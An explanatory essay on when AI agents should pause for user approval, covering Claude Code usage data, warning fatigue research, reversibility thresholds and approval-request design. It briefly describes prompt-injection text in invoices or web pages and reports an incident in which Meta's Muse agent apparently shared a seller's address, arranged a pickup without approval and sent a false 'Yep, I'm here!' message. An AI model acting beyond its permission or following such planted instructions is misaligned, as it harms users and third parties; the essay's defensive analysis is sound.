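Some of the evidence comes from Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the time from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

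Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the rate of interruptions almost doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone.

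The figures don't show that questions wore people down. Since Claude Code starts with approvals on, some users may have needed time to find their preferred setting. Users who reach 750 sessions probably like the tool and trust it more than those who quit early. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. Turning approvals off is a deliberate choice, so the figures don't measure how often people click "yes" without reading.

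Controlled experiments on computer security warnings give better evidence of that. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

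People may keep paying attention to approval requests for longer than to security warnings, because each request concerns something the user asked for and its content changes each time. But if every request has the same layout and blue button, users can easily learn to press the button before reading. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, but gives no figures.

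Unnecessary questions can therefore make the important ones less effective. Suppose a user catches 70% of mistakes when the agent asks a few questions a day, but only 40% when it asks 50. At 50 questions a day, asking about the client email prevents an average loss of €1.96 instead of €3.43. An agent that counts only the 20 seconds each question takes will ask too many questions.

Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers that people be able to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a financial interest in this position, but the argument is reasonable for coding, where a programmer can stop an agent halfway through a bad edit and restore the file.

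The argument is weaker for an email, which takes a moment to send and is then in someone else's inbox. A user who watches closely can interrupt a long hotel search, but will rarely be quick enough to stop the click that books a non-refundable room. Anthropic notes that its figures come almost entirely from software engineering, where people can test and review the work before releasing it.

Companies have tried to make agents ask fewer questions without giving up approval. Claude Code's Plan Mode shows the whole plan at the start, and the user can edit it and approve it once. The user would catch a misunderstanding of the job at this point. They would be less likely to catch a wrong address, because the plan might only say "send the proposal to the client" before the agent has looked up the address.

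OpenAI advises developers to have the agent do all the safe work first and ask immediately before the risky step, when it knows the details. The agent can group several risky actions in one question if they are about to happen and well defined, but it shouldn't include vague later steps. For example, it could show five finished emails with their recipients and ask once. Finer reversibility labels are less likely to help, since in the replay described earlier, using five classes led to about as many pauses as asking before every change.

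### Whether anything can be completely undone

Another objection is that no action is fully reversible, so an agent that took irreversibility seriously would have to ask about everything. Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), an article about environmental law, makes the underlying point that every decision is irreversible in some sense because time moves in only one direction. For example, someone who spends the morning playing tennis can't get the morning back.

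Even an agent's smallest actions can cause irreversible losses. If it archives the wrong email and the user takes three seconds to find it, the user can't get those three seconds back. Asking first would also have taken time the user couldn't get back, so a rule that required the agent to ask before causing any irreversible loss would also require it to ask before asking.

The rule for when an agent asks first has to account for the size of the loss. Losing three seconds and losing a client are both permanent, but only losing the client is worth asking about. Some loss always remains after an undo, so the rule can't depend only on whether there is one. It needs a threshold, even one as rough as leaving archiving off the list of actions that require asking.

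The size of a loss also has to include how easily someone can replace what they lost. A user can earn back €50 but can't replace the only recording of a relative's voice, even if nobody else would pay €1 for it. A cost rule based on market prices would let an agent delete the recording without asking. The user can correct for this by giving the recording a very high value or putting personal recordings on a list of things the agent never deletes without asking.

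### Instructions that may already be the approval

Asking for confirmation can seem pointless when the user has just told the agent to do something. Operator did so in both of OpenAI's published examples. In one, the user told it to email someone and request a password reset, and Operator wrote the message and asked whether to send it. In the other, the user asked it to delete every email with the label "GitHub Notifications", and Operator selected the emails and asked whether to proceed.

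The email example is easier to defend. The user had decided to send an email and who should get it, but hadn't seen the text. An instruction settles the kind of action and the details it states, but not the details the agent fills in later, such as the wording, the size of the jacket or which of two clients called Smith should get the proposal.

In the deletion example, the user had specified the action and the emails, so the only thing left to check was whether Operator had selected the right ones. Operator's question didn't help with that, because it gave neither the number of emails nor their subjects. According to OpenAI's description of the screenshot, two emails were selected and the screen also showed an email about a team meeting. If Operator had named the selected emails in its question, the user would have had a reason to look at them.

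Some instructions leave the agent almost nothing to ask. "Book the non-refundable room at the Station Hotel for 3 May, up to €100" covers the hotel, the date, the price limit and the lack of a refund, so if the agent finds that room for €95, asking first adds little. But if the user said only "book the cheapest room", they may not have realised that the cheapest rate would be non-refundable, so the agent still has a reason to ask.

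OpenAI's current guidance partly reflects this difference. An agent can rename files if the user has explicitly requested it, but it still has to ask immediately before sending a message or confirming a payment. Applied strictly, this rule would require the agent to ask again before paying for the €95 room. That protects users whose agents misread the date or fill in the wrong form, but everyone else has to answer an extra question.

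An instruction from someone other than the user doesn't count as approval. An invoice might contain the words "pay immediately", and a web page might contain instructions for any visiting agent to upload the user's files. OpenAI tells developers to treat such text as untrusted, even when it looks urgent or claims to override the agent's rules.

A broad instruction can also lead the agent to do things the user didn't have in mind. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that Matt J. Robb had Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to screenshots he posted, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer his location and arranged an evening pickup, all without his approval. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. Twelve minutes later, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available, and the buyer eventually left.

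This is one user's account, and the screenshots don't show why Muse shared the location. If the account is accurate, Muse probably treated the pickup as part of the sale it was already handling. Robb may well have wanted it to negotiate the price, but permission to negotiate doesn't necessarily include permission to give a stranger the seller's address. Under OpenAI's guidance, the agent would have had to ask before sharing the location unless it already had specific permission.

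### Costs that fall on other people

Robb could at least decide whether to use an agent, but the buyer had no say in Muse's message and still lost an evening. This raises the question of whether a user can accept a mistake's remaining harm when it affects someone else.

Sellers have usually agreed to accept returns, within the terms they offer. A shop that advertises free returns has agreed to handle some unwanted jackets and can include the expense in its prices. It hasn't agreed to an agent that orders ten jackets to find one that fits, even if its terms don't forbid this. Sellers can also refuse to deal with agents, even when the user has approved the purchase. TechCentral.ie's *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from completing purchases, citing its terms of use and security risks.

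People who receive messages haven't agreed to any terms, but everyone accepts some inconvenience from other people's mistakes. An agent would be useless if it asked before every email because the recipient might waste ten seconds. The inconvenience is worth counting when it affects many people. If an agent invites 40 people to a meeting on the wrong day, the user can move the meeting in a minute, which costs about €0.25 of their time at €15 an hour. If each guest spends 20 seconds on the correction, the guests together lose about €3.33 at the same rate.

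If the agent picks the wrong day one time in 20, the user's expected loss is just over €0.01, well below the €0.11 limit. Each guest loses no more than a few seconds, but including their time raises the total expected loss to about €0.18, so the agent should ask.

Counting the time and money other people could lose from an action affects only whether the agent asks first. The user still decides whether to send the invitation, and keeps every right to return a jacket even if the shop loses money. This addresses the objection that an agent works for its user and shouldn't give strangers' time the same weight, because it might then discourage the user from making such a return.

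A user can't accept a risk of serious harm on someone else's behalf. Before an agent publishes a friend's home address, the user should ask the friend, or the agent should leave the address out. Treating the harm as a high expected loss doesn't capture this well, because it implies that the user could trade the friend's safety for convenience. It is safer to put other people's private information on the list of things the agent always asks about, although a careless user can still say yes.

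### What an approval request should contain

A user can catch a mistake only if the request shows it. OpenAI tells developers to explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data or make the change. If the agent is about to share sensitive data, the request should also state what it will share, with whom and why.

The user also needs to know how to undo the action, by when, and what effects would remain afterward. Someone who knows that returning the wrong jacket would cost €15 may approve the purchase after a quick look, then read the next request carefully because they couldn't undo that action.

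| Action | Vague request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Email a client | "Shall I send the proposal?" | "Send the fee proposal to Anna Berg at Northwind? You can stop it for 10 seconds. After that, she may see our prices." |
| Buy a jacket | "Shall I place the order?" | "Order the blue jacket, size M, for €120 plus €12 express delivery? You can withdraw until 14 days after it arrives. Returning it would cost about €15 and a trip to the post office." |
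| Empty the trash | "Empty the trash?" | "Permanently delete 312 emails, including 40 you deleted this week? You won't be able to restore them." |

The first sentence of a useful request contains the details most likely to be wrong, such as the recipient or the size, so that a user who reads no further may still notice a mistake. The rest has to be short too, because users would skip a shop's full returns policy just as they already skip terms and conditions.

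The recipient and the price shown to the user should come directly from the draft or the checkout page, because the agent's own summary can repeat its mistake. If the agent believes it has addressed an email to Anna Berg but has selected another Anna, its summary will show the right name and the user will approve the wrong email. A screenshot of the finished draft would show the actual address.

When the agent doesn't know how to undo an action, it should write "I couldn't find a returns policy" and let the user decide whether to look for one. Leaving this out would be misleading, because a user who is used to seeing a deadline might assume that the usual 14 or 30 days apply.

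An approval covers only what the request described. Meta applies this principle to Muse's permissions. If the user approves the jacket at €120 and the price rises to €140 before payment, the agent should ask again unless the user has already allowed for a higher price. It should also ask again if the refundable rooms sell out and only a non-refundable one is left at the same price.

An agent may already have done part of a job when the user refuses the next step. Suppose it has reserved a restaurant and asks whether to email the 20 guests, and the user says no because the date is wrong. The agent needs to tell the user that the reservation still exists and when the restaurant starts charging for cancellation, because the user may otherwise assume that refusing the email cancelled the dinner.
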